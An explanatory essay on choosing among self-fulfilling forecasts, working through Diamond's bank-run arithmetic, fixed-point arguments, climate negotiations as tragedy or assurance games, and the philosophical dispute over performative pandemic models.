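# Choosing a forecast when several would come true if announced

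## How more than one forecast can come true

A self-fulfilling forecast comes true at least partly because someone announced it. Sociologists, economists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied such forecasts, mostly to find out whether anyone can predict human affairs in public and still be right. A narrower problem arises when a forecaster has so much influence that any of several different forecasts would come true if announced. For example, a trusted forecaster who predicts that a bank will survive may turn out right, but with the same information could have predicted that it would fail and been right about that too. People usually judge forecasts by comparing them with events, but that doesn't help here because the forecaster in effect chooses what happens by choosing which forecast to announce.

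The forecaster can announce the best of the possible outcomes, announce the most likely one, stay silent, or publish a conditional forecast, stating what will happen if a named condition holds but not claiming that it will hold.

The standard example is the bank run, whose best-known version comes from the sociologist Robert Merton in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton imagines the Last National Bank, which is flourishing in 1932. One Wednesday its president finds two dozen factory workers queueing at the tellers' windows, although payday is Saturday. A rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. Everyone who believes it rushes to withdraw their savings, the queues grow, and by the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Its fundamentals, the facts about a bank that do not depend on what people expect (such as the value of its assets), had been sound. Merton contrasts this with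 astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

Merton's definition is stricter than the one above. He requires the prophecy to begin as a false belief, which then provokes the behaviour that makes it true, and he complains that the prophet will afterwards cite events as proof of having been right all along. This strictness suited his purpose because he wanted to expose an error. His main subject was racial prejudice, in particular that of white trade unionists who shut Black workers out of unions as strikebreakers and so left them little other work than strikebreaking. But the definition is too narrow for the problem of choosing a forecast. If depositors are already nervous and a run is more likely than not, a prediction of a run is hardly false at the outset, yet announcing it may still set off the run. A prediction that the bank will survive may be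 equally self-fulfilling, because it may calm depositors enough to prevent a run.

### Why an accurate public forecast exists

Nobody in Merton's parable is trying to forecast well. In the following decade, economists studied a careful forecaster who knows that the announcement will change behaviour and still wants to be right.

In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the activity it described and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) with an argument about prices, and Herbert Simon made the same point that year about election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster keeps secret and which therefore don't affect events, from public ones, which people hear and may act on. They asked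 when a public prediction can alter events and still come true.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the argument in one dimension in *Performative Prediction*. A performative prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts, and a branch of machine learning now goes by that name. Let y be the outcome, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, such as the share of depositors who withdraw their money. Let ŷ be the forecast. The response function R gives the outcome that follows each announced forecast, so y = R(ŷ). A forecast is accurate after publication if ŷ = R(ŷ), and such a forecast is called a fixed point.

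We can plot R in a square, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the outcome equals the forecast. The curve starts at or above the diagonal, because R(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends at or below it, because R(1) cannot be more than 1. If R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast shifts slightly, then by the intermediate value theorem the curve must meet the diagonal at least once. A forecast at which they meet comes true after everyone has heard it. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of many quantities at once.

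A made-up traffic example shows why the reply to Morgenstern is strong. Suppose that 80% of drivers would take the bridge if they expected it to be empty, and that this share falls by six percentage points for every ten points of forecast traffic, so R(ŷ) = 0.8 − 0.6ŷ. If a forecaster announces 80%, only 32% will take the bridge, as Morgenstern would expect, but if the forecaster announces 50%, then 50% will take it.

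The argument establishes that at least one accurate public forecast exists, but not that there is only one, which is why a forecaster may have to choose. Take R(ŷ) = 3ŷ² − 2ŷ³, a smooth S-shaped curve that meets every condition of the proof. It crosses the diagonal three times, at 0, ½ and 1, so a forecaster could announce any of these figures and be exactly right. Looking back on the result three decades later in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, Grunberg (1986) still claimed only that "at least one" correct prediction exists in most cases.

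At most one forecast can come true if a change in the forecast always moves the outcome by less than the forecast moved. If two could come true, the gap between their outcomes would have to equal the gap between the forecasts and also be smaller than it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a related result for models that engineers keep retraining on data altered by the models' own predictions. Under some conditions on how the errors count, retraining settles on a single stable model if the population responds weakly enough. So more than one forecast can come true only if people react strongly enough, over at least part of the range, to move the outcome by at least as much as the forecast moved.

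People react that strongly when they want to do what everyone else is doing. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides the population into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect of others, like drivers avoiding a jam, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect of others, like depositors in a panic. Grunberg and Modigliani had concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction lay with private predictions, because an accurate public prediction can usually be found once the private one is right. Among trackers, however, the private prediction can be hard even when the public one is easy. Expectations may swing abruptly, so a forecaster who stays silent has to guess which way people will go, and may have no good basis for the guess. A forecaster who publishes and is fully believed doesn't have to guess, because people follow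 the forecast. The accuracy of such a forecast ought to be viewed with suspicion, since publishing it helped make it true.

### A bank with 100 depositors

Whether more than one forecast can come true in a real situation depends on people's incentives, which economists have worked out for banks. Diamond and Dybvig (2000), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, a reprint of their 1983 model, show that ordinary deposit contracts have more than one equilibrium, one of which is a bank run. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by acting differently if everyone else keeps doing the same thing. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, reworked the model for teaching, with figures small enough to check by hand.

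Each of 100 people deposits 1 in a bank. Of these people, 25 will need their cash early and the other 75 can wait. Nobody knows in advance who will need cash early, and the bank cannot verify it afterwards. The bank invests each deposit in an asset worth 1 if sold early and 2 if held to the end. It promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides the rest among those who wait.

The promise of 1.28 is a form of insurance. Someone who held the assets directly would get 1 if they needed cash early and 2 if they didn't. Diamond's depositors dislike risk, so they prefer the bank's 1.28 early or 1.81 later. (On his scale of their satisfaction, the bank scores 0.391 and direct ownership 0.375.) The same promise exposes the bank to runs, because a hundred claims of 1.28 come to 128, and the bank would get only 100 if it sold all its assets early.

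If only the 25 withdraw, the bank pays out 32 and keeps 68, which grows to 136. Shared among 75 people, that is 1.81 each. A patient depositor who expects this will wait, since 1.81 is more than 1.28. If instead all the others rush to withdraw, the money runs out after 78 withdrawals and anyone who waited gets nothing, so a patient depositor who expects a rush will join it. When n people withdraw early, each person who waits receives 2(100 − 1.28n)/(100 − n). The tipping point is n = 56.25, where that amount falls to 1.28.

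Suppose a forecaster announces how many people will withdraw early, and every depositor believes the figure. The payouts then determine the response function.

| Withdrawals announced | What waiting would pay | What a patient depositor does | Withdrawals that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 | waits | 25 |
| 40 | 1.63 | waits | 25 |
| 56 | 1.29 | waits | 25 |
| 57 | 1.26 | withdraws | 100 |
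| 70 | 0.69 | withdraws | 100 |
| 100 | nothing | withdraws | 100 |

In the first and last rows, the number of people who withdraw matches the number announced. "25 will withdraw" is accurate once people believe it, and so is "100 will withdraw". The bank's assets are the same in every row. Situations in which each person's best action depends on what the others do are called coordination games, and they often have several equilibria.

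The outcome in the table jumps from 25 to 100 between one row and the next, so this response function is not continuous, and the proof from the 1950s does not cover it. It still has a fixed point, because a response that never falls as the forecast rises has one even if it jumps. A downward jump can leave no fixed point. If every driver avoids the bridge as soon as the forecast passes 50%, and every driver takes it otherwise, no traffic forecast can come true. In a less artificial setting, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a whole economy of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data. The bank, by contrast, has more than one accurate forecast.

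Both of its fixed points can also be reached from a forecast that is slightly off. Diamond points out that a patient depositor who expects 27 withdrawals still waits, and one who expects 97 still runs. A forecaster who first announced 27 would therefore see 25 withdrawals, correct the figure, and be exactly right about every similar bank from then on. One who first announced 97 would see 100 and, after the same correction, also be right from then on. Neither would have any evidence from the record that a different announcement would have worked equally well. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points of this kind to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the forecast.

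A run on a calm bank requires a large shift in beliefs, which takes something that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. Diamond's example is a newspaper story that the bank is doing badly. The story could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because each of them might expect the rest to act on it. A public forecast from a trusted source is at least as good an example.

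Someone other than the forecaster may be able to remove the second fixed point. If the bank can convince depositors that it will stop paying out after 25 withdrawals, those who wait are sure of 1.81 whatever the others try to do. The response function then becomes a flat line at 25, and only one accurate forecast remains. In practice, the number of people who genuinely need cash varies, so a bank that suspends payment will turn some of them away. Government deposit insurance avoids this problem by guaranteeing the promised sums out of taxation, though Diamond warns that the guarantee may distort incentives if regulation is poor. The choice between forecasts matters only where neither measure is in place, or where depositors doubt it.

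### Why hedging does not help

A cautious forecaster might announce a probability instead of either number. A patient depositor who is risk-neutral cares only about his average payout. If there is no run, waiting brings him 1.81 and withdrawing brings 1.28, so he gains 0.53 by waiting. If there is a run, joining it brings him 1 on average, since the bank's 100 goes to 100 claimants, and waiting brings him nothing, so he loses 1 by waiting. If he believes the chance of a run is p, waiting is the better bet as long as 0.53(1 − p) is greater than p, which is true for p up to about 35%.

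Therefore, if the announced chance is 10%, no patient depositor withdraws and no run happens, so the forecast is ten points too high. Announcing 50% makes all of them withdraw, which makes the run certain and the forecast fifty points too low, even if the forecaster sincerely believed it. Only announcements of 0% and 100% come true.

Risk-neutrality is an awkward simplification, because a risk-neutral person would have no reason to use this bank. By Diamond's figures, they would expect 1.75 from holding the assets directly and 1.68 from the bank. But giving depositors the risk aversion that Diamond assumes makes matters worse for the hedger. Receiving nothing is infinitely bad on his scale, so if the bank divided its assets equally among all who ran, any believed chance of a run above zero would be enough to start one. The 35% figure is therefore best read as a generous estimate of how much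 doubt this bank can survive.

A forecaster could also make a statement too vague to be wrong, such as "between 25 and 100 people will withdraw". Depositors would learn nothing from it, so unless the announcement itself alarmed them, they would do what they would have done without it.

Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster who chooses among predictions at random can always achieve a form of accuracy called calibration, even where the response function jumps. Calibration here means that forecasts match outcomes on average across a chosen set of groupings. In a crude version for the bank example, the forecaster announces a 36% chance of a run 35 times in 100 and a 34% chance the rest of the time. A run always follows the 36% forecast and never the 34% one. Over many banks, the forecasts average about 35%, and about 35% of the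 banks fail.

This is a close to absurd way out of the difficulty. Anyone who sorted the forecasts by figure would see that 34% meant a bank was safe and 36% meant it would fail, and the average would look accurate only because a third of the banks had failed. Perdomo acknowledges that forecasts can pass every test of calibration and still lead to poor equilibria, and that in his worst case they explain none of the variation in outcomes. An accurate forecast is available in nearly every case, but accuracy is a weaker reason to choose a forecast than it sounds.

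### What each rule pays

Accuracy does not determine which forecast to announce, so some other rule must, and in this bank the choice of rule affects how much money depositors receive. Without a run, the 25 early depositors receive 32 between them and the 75 patient ones receive 136, for a total of 168. In a run, the depositors receive a total of 100.

Suppose that the background chance of a run is 70%. The background chance is the forecaster's estimate of how likely an outcome is if no forecast is announced. In this example, only the forecaster can know it, because depositors who put the chance of a run at 70% would already be past their threshold of 35%, and the run would be certain. For example, the forecaster might have learned that a newspaper will probably print a gloomy story tomorrow, while the depositors suspect nothing.

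If the forecaster announces the best outcome, that the bank will survive, everyone believes it, only the 25 withdraw, and depositors take home 168. If the forecaster says nothing, depositors have a 30% chance of taking home 168 and a 70% chance of taking home 100, for an average of 120.4. If the forecaster announces the most likely outcome, a run, then the run happens and depositors take home 100. Announcing the most likely outcome is worse than saying nothing because it makes a probable run certain. Yet either forecast, of survival or of a run, would be recorded as correct.

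The ranking depends on the background chance, as the same arithmetic shows for two lower values.

| What the forecaster does | Background chance 20% | Background chance 40% | Background chance 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the best outcome | 168 | 168 | 168 |
| Announces the most likely outcome | 168 | 168 | 100 |
| Stays silent | 154.4 | 140.8 | 120.4 |
| Publishes the background chance itself | 168 | 100 | 100 |

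At 20% or 40%, the best outcome is also the most likely, so the two rules lead to the same announcement. They differ only when the bad outcome is more likely. In the last row, at 40%, a forecaster who names the more likely outcome saves the bank, while another with the same information who publishes the percentage destroys it, because 40% is above the depositors' threshold. It isn't clear which of them has followed the rule "announce what is most likely", and in this bank the difference between the two results is 68.

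The table leaves out conditional forecasts. "If the others wait, you will do better by waiting" is true here under every background chance, but the payoff from announcing it depends on how depositors interpret a statement that doesn't include a prediction of what the others will do.

Two features of the example make the rule of announcing the best outcome look better than it is. One is that everyone agrees which outcome is best. Early depositors average 1 in a run and get 1.28 without one, and patient depositors average 1 and get 1.81, so they all prefer the bank to survive. But when buyers choose between two rival technologies, some may do better if the first wins and others if the second does.

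The other is the assumption that every depositor hears the forecast, believes it, and goes on believing it when the gloomy story appears. Speculators may not be so trusting when a central bank promises to hold a currency peg (a fixed exchange rate). Palacio-Vera shows that in his population of trackers, any of a range of public predictions comes true if everyone fully believes it, but every one fails if people believe it only in part. If people go halfway towards a prediction that seven-eighths of them will cooperate, for example, only seven-sixteenths do.

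Diamond's bank can withstand more disbelief than that. Suppose the forecaster announces 25 withdrawals, but some of the 75 patient depositors do not believe it and run. With 31 such sceptics, 56 people withdraw. The forecast is wrong about the number, but those who waited still get 1.29, slightly more than they would have had by running. With 32 sceptics, those who waited get 1.26, less than running would have given them. So the reassuring forecast can survive the disbelief of about two in five patient depositors. The assumption of full belief will need testing against evidence of how trusting real audiences are, once the case for each of the four answers has been made.

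## The case for announcing the best outcome

A forecaster can honestly announce the best outcome if announcing it would make it come true. Suppose she puts the background chance of a bank run at 70% and knows that depositors will believe whatever she announces. Before she speaks, she does not expect the bank to survive, but she does expect it to survive if she says it will. Once she has decided to say so, she can sincerely believe her own forecast. The same is true if she decides to forecast a run. Either forecast would be true, but a run would cost depositors much of their savings, so she needs a further reason to forecast one.

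People already choose forecasts this way when they predict their own actions. Someone who tells a friend "I'll be there at six" is making a forecast and will usually make it come true. Nobody thinks it dishonest to ask first whether six is a good time. The case for announcing the best outcome extends this habit to predictions about other people, which causes most of the difficulty.

### Beliefs that make themselves true

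The reasoning is easiest to follow for one person's private beliefs. *When wishful thinking works*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets it out and credits the idea to Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents. Suppose you assign probabilities P to some propositions, and the true probabilities depend on the ones you assign. Let f(P) be the true probabilities if you believe P. This f is a response function, with your belief in place of the public forecast, and if it is continuous it has at least one fixed point. If it has several, you will be right whichever you believe. The post concludes that you may as well believe the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

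The post's example is an ailment that a placebo can cure even if the patient knows the pill is a placebo, provided she believes it will work. The post gives no figures, so the ones here are made up. Let b be the chance of recovery that the patient believes she has, and let her real chance be 0.1 + 0.8(3b² − 2b³). A patient who is certain she won't recover then has a 10% chance of recovery, and one who is certain she will has a 90% chance. Belief and real chance match at three values, about 15%, 50% and about 85%. A patient who believes 15% is accurate, but she would be just as accurate, and much more likely to recover, if she believed 85%.

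Believing 100% would do better still, since it brings a 90% chance. The post excludes this belief because nobody can hold it for that reason. A patient who talks herself into certainty because it gives her a 90% chance already thinks her chance is 90%. But really believing 90% gives her a chance of about 88%. Once she notices that, she believes 88%, which gives her about 87%, and so on down to 85%. In the post's terms, if you choose P for the sake of f(P), then you really believe f(P), and the true probabilities are f(f(P)). This reasoning leaves your belief unchanged only if P is a fixed point.

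A doctor is under no such constraint. She can tell the patient that recovery is certain while privately expecting 90%, and if the patient believes her, the lie gives the patient a better chance than the truth would. A doctor who cared only about consequences would therefore lie. Belief is restricted to fixed points automatically, but announcements are not, so the forecaster has to adopt the restriction as a rule. She considers only forecasts that will be accurate once she has announced them, and chooses the one with the best consequences. In this example, the rule excludes the useful lie and so lowers the patient's chance of recovery by about five percentage points.

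The post also describes ordinary decisions as choosing the best of several self-fulfilling beliefs. If you always act as you believe you will, then every belief about your next action is a fixed point, and choosing the best one means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, as decision theorists recommend.

The American philosopher William James made a similar case. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, he imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by making a dangerous leap. Confidence will help him across and doubt will make him fall, so either expectation would come true. James favors the one that saves the climber's life: "Believe, and you shall be right." His 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe* gives a more everyday example. Whether another person comes to like you often depends on whether you assume they do and trust them. If you wait for proof, they probably never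 will. James concludes that where faith in a fact can help create it, a ban on believing ahead of the evidence would be "an insane logic".

James permits slightly more than Garrabrant does, because he lets a climber feel certain of success even if that confidence gives him only a nine-in-ten chance. By Garrabrant's standard, the climber should believe only that he has that chance. James also claims, more broadly, that people may adopt a religious faith even where the evidence does not compel it. But his argument from beliefs that help make themselves true applies only to truths "dependent on our personal action", so it gives the climber no reason to believe that the rock on the far side is solid.

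### When other people bear the consequences

James was replying to the mathematician W. K. Clifford, whose example was a shipowner. As the University of Notre Dame's *Take a Leap of Faith* retells it, the owner lets himself believe without sufficient evidence that his ship is seaworthy, and it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths. Unlike the climber's belief, the owner's harmed other people and could not help keep the ship afloat. When a forecaster announces that a bank will survive, belief may bring about the result, as it may for the climber, but the forecaster is also putting other people at risk, as the shipowner did, because their money is at stake.

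The mathematics of the private case does not determine how the forecaster should take those other people into account. *When wishful thinking works* briefly considers a game in which one player makes the best response to what he expects, and the other, knowing this, picks the best fixed point. The game ends in the equilibrium that is best for the player who picks. A forecaster facing a trusting public is in that player's position, so she will choose the outcome that is best by her own standards unless something makes her use the public's. In the bank example this makes no difference, because every depositor wants the bank to survive. Where people disagree about which outcome is best, whether she may choose for them is a question of consent and authority that needs separate treatment.

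A defender can still reply that the forecaster settles matters for other people whichever accurate forecast she announces. Depositors have no more consented to a forecast of a run than to one of survival, so the fact that they bear the consequences doesn't favor the gloomier forecast. It does give the forecaster reason to be much surer of the facts than someone gambling only with their own life. Clifford's shipowner was too easily convinced, and a well-meaning forecaster could make the same mistake.

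### Climate policy as a tragedy or as a problem of trust

Several philosophers have analyzed a case where states, rather than depositors, respond to what experts announce. The experts usually announce a model, a simplified account of why states behave as they do, and people draw a forecast from it.

The model is the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Matthew Kopec explains it with ten farmers who share a pasture. Each goat earns its owner e^(1 − n/10) pounds, where n is the total number of goats. If every farmer keeps one goat, they earn £10 in total. But whatever the others do, a farmer earns the most by keeping ten. If they all do this, their hundred goats earn about a penny in total. (Kopec gives 12 pence, but his formula yields 1.2 pence.) Greenhouse gases seem to fit the pattern, because a country keeps the whole benefit of burning coal while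 the damage falls on everyone. In 2014 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research, expressed high confidence that climate change is a tragedy of the commons.

With two countries, the tragedy becomes what economists call the prisoner's dilemma. CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem*, part of an economics textbook, ranks the four possible results for each country from best to worst. One country's ranking is below, and the other's is the same with the roles reversed.

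| Tragedy of the commons | The other country cuts emissions | The other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This country cuts emissions | Good | Worst |
| This country carries on | Best | Bad |

Each country does better by carrying on as before, whether or not the other cuts its emissions. A forecast that the other country will cut therefore gives it no reason to cut its own. The response function is flat, meaning that both countries act the same way whatever is forecast, so "both will carry on" is the only forecast that can come true.

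The textbook's second game is an assurance problem, in which each country is willing to cut emissions if it can be sure the other will.

| Assurance problem | The other country cuts emissions | The other country carries on |
|---|---|---|
| This country cuts emissions | Best | Worst |
| This country carries on | Good | Bad |

Swapping only the "best" and "good" results makes this a coordination game with two equilibria. If each country expects the other to cut emissions, both cut, and if each expects the other to carry on, both carry on. Suppose the results score from 4 for the best down to 1 for the worst, and q is the chance that the other country cuts. Cutting is then worth 1 + 3q on average and carrying on is worth 2 + q, so cutting is better when q is above one half. Different scores would move this threshold. CORE Econ notes that countries which judge one another by past behaviour may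 stay stuck in the bad equilibrium.

DeCanio and Fremstad (2013), in *Game theory and climate diplomacy*, argue that which table fits depends on how severe the risks of climate change are and how governments perceive them. They examined all 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the four results without ties, and found 25 that might describe climate talks. They think the scientific evidence of severe risk points to a coordination game, not a prisoner's dilemma. A government that fears the collapse of civilisation if even a few large countries keep polluting will prefer joint cuts to a free ride, but one that cares more about outcompeting its rivals will prefer the free ride.

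In *Game Theory and the Self-Fulfilling Climate Tragedy* (2017), Kopec suggests that the tragedy model may predict successfully because it influences negotiators. Those who accept the model expect other countries to defect, so they defect themselves. Each failed summit then looks like further evidence for the model. Even a government that rejects the model has reason to plan for defection, because other governments may accept the model.

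Kopec describes two effects the model may have had on governments. If it has only lowered their expectations of one another, the second table still applies, and a trusted forecast of cooperation could come true. But Kopec also thinks that governments may have come to value economic output in the way the model assumes. In that case, the first table applies, and governments won't cut emissions even if they are reassured that the others will. Someone would have to change their preferences back or change the costs.

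Kopec's evidence for either effect is indirect. He cites five signs, taken from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on financial markets, that an economic model may be fulfilling its own predictions: its assumptions are not strictly true, it has scientific prestige, it is simple but explains a lot, even doubters have reason to use it, and people who act on it make its assumptions truer. MacKenzie's best case is the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options (contracts that give a right to buy or sell at a set price). Traders adopted the formula after 1973, and market prices moved closer to those it predicted until the turbulence of the late 1980s ended the match. Kopec also cites experiments in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the split or leave both with nothing. Students who had taken economics courses proposed and accepted more unequal splits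 than other students. The courses may have taught them to, as Kopec believes, but students who choose economics may already think that way.

The tragedy model shows all five signs, but neither MacKenzie nor Kopec treats them as proof. Kopec says a firm conclusion would require interviews with leaders and negotiators to find out whether the model changed their thinking and whether that change altered what they did. He has not done these interviews, and his evidence is about traders and students, so his case that the tragedy is self-fulfilling is only a plausible hypothesis about states.

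Ortmann and Veit (2023) argue in *Theory Roulette* that the failure of climate talks fits several models equally well, including the tragedy of the commons, the assurance problem, and explanations based on ordinary human error, such as underestimating a danger that seems far away. They conclude that experts must choose a model partly on practical grounds, and should not choose one that might help to cause a catastrophe. They compare using the tragedy model to playing Russian roulette when one could leave the gun unloaded.

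They cite a 2004 experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross as evidence that descriptions matter. Participants cooperated much more often in a prisoner's dilemma when it was called the Community Game than when it was called the Wall Street Game. This is better evidence than Kopec's, because the experimenters changed only the name. It also suggests that the participants' real preferences were not those of the first table, since someone who truly preferred the free ride would have taken it under either name. The experiment doesn't show whether governments, which have far more at stake and years to calculate, are as sensitive to a name.

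### Whether the good outcome is an equilibrium

Everything so far assumes that the good outcome is a fixed point. If it isn't, announcing it is a false forecast, and anyone who acts on it may suffer. In the first table, a country that trusts a forecast of universal cuts and cuts its own emissions ends up with the worst result. A bank can also lack a good equilibrium. If the assets of the bank with 100 depositors grew to less than about 1.41 instead of 2, patient depositors would do better to withdraw even if everyone else waited, so no forecast of survival could come true.

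A forecaster could easily overlook this in CORE Econ's third game. Each country badly wants to avoid an outcome in which neither cuts emissions, but would most like only the other to cut. Joint cuts have the highest combined value, so a forecaster asked for the best outcome would naturally name them. But each country would abandon joint cuts once it felt sure that the other would cut. The only equilibria are those in which one country cuts and the other does not, so a forecaster who makes only accurate forecasts can choose only which country cuts.

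Ortmann and Veit try to show that experts can decide whether to announce the tragedy model without first settling whether it is correct. If it is correct, they say, catastrophe will come whatever experts announce, though avoiding the model might delay it. If it is wrong, announcing it risks a catastrophe that a different description would avoid. They conclude that avoiding the model is at least as good as announcing it in either case.

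Ortmann and Veit's comparison leaves out the harm that the hopeful description may do if the tragedy is real. Governments in an assurance problem need to trust one another, but in a tragedy trust achieves nothing and they need to change the payoffs, for example by making clean energy cheaper, sharing the costs of cutting emissions, or shaming countries that do nothing. Governments that believe they have only a problem of trust may put too little effort into these measures. The remedies do overlap, since cheap clean energy helps in every version of the game.

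Ortmann and Veit also answer the charge of wishful thinking. They say that practical considerations are unavoidable when the evidence supports the models equally, and that a self-fulfilling tragedy model would be a poor description anyway because it leaves out its own influence. The second reply is a good one. In an assurance problem, a forecast that both countries will carry on emitting may come true, but the tragedy model would still be wrong about the reason, because it implies that a country gains by carrying on even when the other cuts. A forecaster could reject that explanation simply because it is inaccurate. The first reply depends on whether the evidence really is equal, and Ortmann and Veit cite reasons to think it counts against the tragedy model. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that many people who share a resource do cooperate, where the simple model predicts none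 will, and renewable power has become cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants in many places. But Kopec concedes that decades of failed negotiations may count in the tragedy model's favour.

Those failures can't settle the question, because two countries that have never cut their emissions may be in either a tragedy or the bad equilibrium of an assurance problem. To tell the two apart, a forecaster has to judge what each country would do if it were sure the other would cut its emissions, a situation that may never have arisen. With so little evidence, hope can easily influence the judgement. Soon after the Paris Agreement of 2015, Kopec suggested that it might be a sign that the tragedy was weakening. CORE Econ later wrote that nobody can enforce the agreement and that the plans countries had submitted under it were not yet consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

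A small error of this kind can reverse the decision. Suppose people will believe a forecast of cooperation, and that this will raise welfare by 10 units if the good equilibrium exists and lower it by 30 if it doesn't. The announcement is worth making only if the chance that the equilibrium exists is above 75%. A forecaster who would estimate 65% if she had no stake, but whose hopes raise her estimate to 80%, will make an announcement that does harm on average. She also loses the defence from honesty, because she can no longer say that the forecast is sure to come true once she announces it. The best protection is probably to have someone else judge which outcomes are equilibria before anyone asks which is best.

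### When a harmful forecast is already circulating

In *Performative Paternalism*, Ortmann (2025) develops the argument of his earlier paper with Veit into a general defence of choosing a model for its effect on people's behaviour. He is replying to philosophers who hold that scientists must never do this, because it would be deceitful and would take decisions away from the public.

Ortmann points out that people sometimes do this openly and nobody objects. Economists who design auctions use their models to shape the bidding, governments commission them to do so, and everyone knows that the rules could have been different. The choice is harder to defend when a scientist has no such mandate and does not announce the aim. Ortmann calls such a choice paternalistic if the scientist makes it for other people's welfare without their consent, and he defends it only when a self-fulfilling description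 is already doing harm.

In such a situation, Ortmann says, a scientist can keep using the description, stop making any statement, or replace it with another description. Keeping the old description prolongs its effects, silence takes away information that people were relying on, and a replacement steers behaviour in another direction. The scientist can't obtain the consent of everyone affected in any of the three cases. She therefore has to make a choice for other people that reflects her values, and Ortmann infers that at least one of the options must be justified. Continuing to use a harmful description because it is simple and predicts well is also a value judgement, since it ranks simplicity above the harm.

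The argument works well against a scientist who thinks that carrying on as before is neutral, but it gives much less support to announcing the best outcome. Ortmann says that the justified option depends on the circumstances, and it could be silence. The inference that "at least one must be justified" is also open to doubt, since some philosophers believe that every option a person has can be wrong. Even if we accept it, we still have to compare the likely results of the three options, which requires knowing whether a better equilibrium exists.

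Ortmann ends by limiting the defence further. The scientist has to establish that the harmful effects are present, or that influence is unavoidable for some other reason. She should also ask whether she could make the situation an open one, like the auction, by telling people what she is doing and why. Ortmann denies that his argument justifies deceit, or wilful ignorance of a model's effects. He accepts that disclosure will not always be practical, and thinks, for example, that the climate panel's summary for policymakers has no room for an elaborate account of its own influence. That seems a weak excuse, as a sentence or two would often be enough.

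Ortmann thinks Kopec has made the climate case convincingly by Ortmann's test, although Kopec claims only that it is likely. For a bank, the test distinguishes two situations with the same payoffs. If a rumour of failure is already leading depositors to withdraw their money, an economist who has been repeating it can't call her next statement neutral, and she may be justified in correcting the rumour. If the depositors are calm and nobody has predicted anything, Ortmann's defence does not apply, and a forecaster who wants to reassure them has to justify speaking at all.

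## The case for announcing the most likely outcome

People who ask a forecaster whether a bank will survive want to know what will happen. The main argument for announcing the most likely outcome is that her role obliges her to tell them, regardless of what she hopes. If the answer is alarming, the bank's managers, regulators or elected politicians can decide how to respond. A meteorologist who predicted sunshine to cheer people up would be doing the job badly, even if the cheerfulness did a lot of good. But a weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, and it is harder to say what the duty requires when the forecast decides the outcome. Philosophers have recently argued about that duty in connection with pandemic models.

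### The dispute over pandemic models

In March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected how Covid-19 would spread under different policies. As White recounts, the most extreme projection was 500,000 deaths in the UK if the country did nothing. The government had planned only to slow the virus down, but after the report it adopted most of the measures the team recommended. Deaths never reached that figure, and critics called the model too pessimistic, although people had changed their behaviour partly because of it.

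Van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021) that a pandemic model may deserve credit for its effects as well as its accuracy. They compare the model to a doctor's warning that a patient will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking and drinking. If the warning makes him change his habits and he lives, nobody thinks worse of the doctor.

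Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard replied in 2022 that influencing outcomes "is never a legitimate purpose for a model", a claim that van Basshuysen quotes and disputes in *Performative Power in Science*. Winsberg argues in an essay of his own that policymakers use models to compare the costs and benefits of measures such as lockdowns, and that the comparison is circular if modellers decide beforehand which measure is best and build the model to push people towards it. He adds that the public also loses its right to policies that reflect its own values rather than the modellers'. Winsberg and Harvard want modellers to say what would follow from each policy, a kind of conditional forecast, and leave the choice to others.

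Economists who design auctions show that "never" is too strong. Van Basshuysen makes the same point about market design in *Austinian Model Evaluation* (2023). In *Performative Power in Science*, he argues that the danger lies instead in forecasts whose influence exceeds the evidence for them. His example is a 2010 finding by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that countries with public debt above 90% of national income had shrinking economies. Governments cited it to justify spending cuts before a graduate student and his co-authors found a spreadsheet error and other flaws. This standard rules out influential forecasts that rest on bad evidence, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose between two forecasts that would both come true.

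The two sides' views on choosing a forecast are closer than they seem. Van Basshuysen and colleagues would let people judge a model's effects only after its release. When modellers are building, selecting or releasing a model, they write, "there should be no wishful modelling". They fear that steering the public would involve deceit and make models less reliable. White adds that people may disagree about which outcomes are desirable.

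In 2023, Donal Khosrowi, who also co-wrote the paper, turned this rule into a test he calls orthogonality. By the definition Ortmann quotes, modellers' choices should stay the same if their views about which outcome is desirable changed. Suppose a forecaster announces that a bank will survive because she wants depositors to keep their savings. If she had bet money on the bank's failure, she would have announced a run, so her forecast fails the test. A forecast of whatever she thinks most likely would pass.

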